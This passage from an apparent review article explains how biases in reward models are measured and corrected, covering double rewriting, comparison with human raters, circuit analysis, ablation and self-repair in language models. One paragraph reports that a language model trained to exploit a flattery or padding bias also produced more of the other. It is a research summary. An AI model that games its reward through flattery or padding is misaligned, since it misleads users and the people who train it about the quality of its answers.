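where X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are a long and a short version of the same response. Write Re(y, 1) for a language model's longer rewrite of y, and Re(y, 0) for its shorter one. The obvious estimate for a short response is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y), leaving out the prompt for brevity. But this credits length with everything else the rewriter improved. RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite back to the original length and compares the two rewritten texts:

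- for a short response: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))
- for a long response: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

The estimate is the average of these differences over the dataset. Both texts in each comparison come from the rewriter, so correcting typos raises both scores and doesn't affect the difference.

The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer dataset, with their scores. One is a short, carelessly typed answer about the history of video games. It scored 0.117, its longer rewrite 0.155, and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length, which compares the original with the longer rewrite, is 0.038. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is 0.007. Averaged over all eight answers, the estimates are 0.019 and 0.002. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect, but they show how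 much a single rewrite can exaggerate it.

### When the rewriting errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is right on average under two conditions. Let ξ stand for all the features that the rewriter may change by accident. One condition is that the accidental changes have the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes W. The other is that the score is a sum of two parts, one that depends on ξ and one that depends on W and the features the rewriter leaves alone. The expected difference is then

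[score from W = 1 + average score from ξ] − [score from W = 0 + average score from ξ]

and the two averages cancel. The team presents these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and the theorem as a demonstration that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

Another printed example shows how the first condition can fail. The attribute was sentiment, and the original response listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. To make the sentiment negative, the rewriter changed this to "unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive version. RATE attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, but the negative version is also false, and a second rewrite can't remove an error that occurs in only one direction.

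Rewriters may make such one-sided errors regularly. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an automated judge rated ordinary rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute but 7.97 when they removed one. A more careful rewriting method narrowed the gap, scoring 9.60 for additions and 9.32 for removals. We can't tell from the ratings whether the lower-rated rewrites changed too much or left some of the attribute in place, but either would bias the estimate.

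The second condition matters because rewriting tidies the texts. If a reward model favoured length only in carelessly written answers, comparing two tidy ones would not reveal the preference. Some attributes also cannot be edited sensibly. When a neutral question about folding clothes so that they are "always the same size" was rewritten to have negative sentiment, the phrase became "annoyingly the same size".

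### What RATE found

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. One test measured how a film review's score depends on whether the review starts with a vowel, which should hardly matter. They added typos only to the reviews that did start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6 because the rewriter had also corrected the typos, and a second rewrite that started with a vowel again also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would imply that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives the correct answer of zero. As the share of misspelled words rose, the single-rewrite estimate for the whole dataset moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

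Another test of RATE used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of review length, which should again be near zero. The share of long reviews was raised from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and lowered to match among negative ones. A plain comparison of long and short reviews then showed a large effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout.

The team also applied RATE to several leading reward models. The effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than plain comparisons had suggested, and the effect of sentiment was larger. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of how researchers measured it. One of the models was built to correct biases in an earlier one, including length bias. RATE showed less improvement on length than the plain comparison did, and the correction may have made the model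 penalise complexity. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### Reward models and raters

A RATE estimate for length describes how one rewriter's way of lengthening responses affects one reward model's scores, averaged over a particular set of prompts. It doesn't show whether the raters like long responses. To find out, someone has to show them the edited responses, which amounts to doing the random padding from the earlier length example.

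*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Pairs of responses were made by the double-rewrite method, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. The preference for lists mostly matched the raters' own. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon.

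Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but this figure overstates the bias. If a model and the raters each preferred the altered response half the time, for unrelated reasons, they would disagree on half the pairs even though neither favoured the feature on average. The gap between how often the models and the raters chose the altered response is a better measure, and it averaged 20.5 percentage points.

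Reber and colleagues acknowledge that neither test shows how a language model will behave after training on the reward. RLHF may produce responses unlike any that the developer rewrote.

### A known graph with unlabelled nodes

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that a neural network's computation graph is its causal graph, so researchers don't have to guess it. They know every connection and weight, can read every activation (a number that one part of the network passes to another), and can set any activation to any value. They can ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its output on an unrelated prompt. They can also patch in an activation from a chosen second prompt and see whether the answer changes accordingly. The effect of such a change on the output is identifiable because researchers can make the change and observe the result.

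But safety claims are usually about concepts such as refusal or honesty, and no node in the computation graph is labeled "honesty". A researcher has to infer which activations correspond to which concept, so identifiability becomes a problem again.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. Suppose a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request. This shows that the layer contains information about refusal, but the network may not use it. If changing those activations makes the model refuse more often, the researcher has shown a causal effect on the prompts tested. The researcher still hasn't shown that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against a new jailbreak.

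They therefore ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are measuring (the estimand), the set of changes the claim covers (the intervention class), and the set of explanations the evidence can't distinguish (the equivalence class). They illustrate the equivalence class with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them won't reveal which one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet will.

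In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That share depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and the team attributes the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

### Several explanations of one network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of an equivalence class. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node alone is enough to produce it. A circuit is a part of the network thought to produce the output. A common way to test one is to switch off everything else and see whether the output stays the same. The table shows the predicted result for each candidate circuit.

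| Circuit | Output when nobody intervenes | Output if X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output if X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | X | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| *The actual network* | X | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the common test. A preference for simple explanations wrongly rules out the third, which has both nodes, and doesn't distinguish between the other two. Setting one node at a time while X is 0 rules out those two and leaves the correct circuit. More varied interventions can therefore restore identifiability, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which interventions they need.

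*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

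One study started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behave like each algorithm's intermediate steps when a researcher swaps in activations from other inputs. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Even this stricter test, which uses interventions, didn't show which algorithm the network was running or where.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

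In these counts, two circuits that differ by a single connection are separate explanations, though a researcher might regard them as variants of one. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a related problem in language models. Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks had largely the same components. Removing such a circuit damages performance on the task, but that doesn't show the circuit is specific to it. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied from example to example.

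An easy safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with probes for sentiment in BERT. The probes beat chance at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Much of what the probes detected must therefore have been available without anything the network had learned to compute.

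### Self-repair

Even directly measuring a component's contribution by ablating it can mislead, because later layers may offset the change. McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention layers of a seven-billion-parameter language model one at a time, on 1,209 prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the answer's score before conversion to a probability. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, so nothing obvious in its training would have taught it to compensate for missing parts.

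*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between prompts, and removing a helpful head sometimes even improved the prediction. Some of the repair comes from normalisation, which rescales the network's final activations to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink those activations, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

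Self-repair can be an ordinary case of cancellation. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one reads that contribution and subtracts 0.7x, for a net increase of 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The early component's direct effect is x, and its total effect is 0.3x. In the faithfulness example, length likewise had a direct effect on the score and an opposing one through headings. Both numbers are correct, but they are different estimands, and an ablation measures only the total effect.

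It could also work differently, with a backup component that does nothing until the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to distinguish the two by weakening a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and in each found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the verdict. They moved those neurons' signal in steps from its normal value, λ = 1, to its value for the opposite statement, λ = −1. A backup should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then switch on. A component that was opposing the signal all along should change steadily, following

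contribution = baseline + γλ

with a negative γ. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of them it was negative. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition exists in the intact network and that deleting the signal merely releases it. They had chosen the 81 components for their visible connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

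On either account, removing components one at a time can miss important ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94%. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found similar compensation without complete removal, when researchers stored some of a network's weights at low precision, as developers often do to save memory.

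A small change after an ablation is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. If a developer switched off the component that carries a length bias and scores barely moved, other components might be compensating. But this compensation is usually incomplete, so ablations still reveal many of the components that matter most.

### Claims limited to the tested change

A developer who wants a less biased reward model could reply that this ambiguity matters little, because a change that reduces the bias in tests achieves the developer's goal whether or not anyone has found the true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable, provided that researchers say their goal is prediction or control.

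Bharadwaj and colleagues brought reward models closer to human raters without a causal graph of the raters or an account of the network's internals. They gave the models extra training on pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature always lost. The average gap between models and raters fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. The target is also easy to state for simple features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures its biases by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold type.

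An intervention's effect on one dataset may not carry over to another, even for the same model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to reduce flattery by finding a direction in a reward model's activations that separates agreement with the user from disagreement, then removing it. It measured how often a reward model changed a correct judgment when the user suggested a wrong answer. For one model, removing the direction cut this rate from 50.0% to 36.2% on general-knowledge questions but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% on school mathematics. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the increase on mathematics.

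An intervention can also change features other than the one it targets. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Beigi and colleagues found that reward models represent flattery and padding in nearly the same way, and that a language model trained to exploit one also did more of the other. Removing a "flattery direction" might therefore change how a reward model treats length, for better or worse.

The reply therefore works for a claim such as "this change reduced this bias in this reward model on these prompts". Because the tests require few resources, a developer can repeat them on each new reward model. The developer can also repeat them on the responses that a language model starts to produce during RLHF, where earlier test results are least likely to hold.
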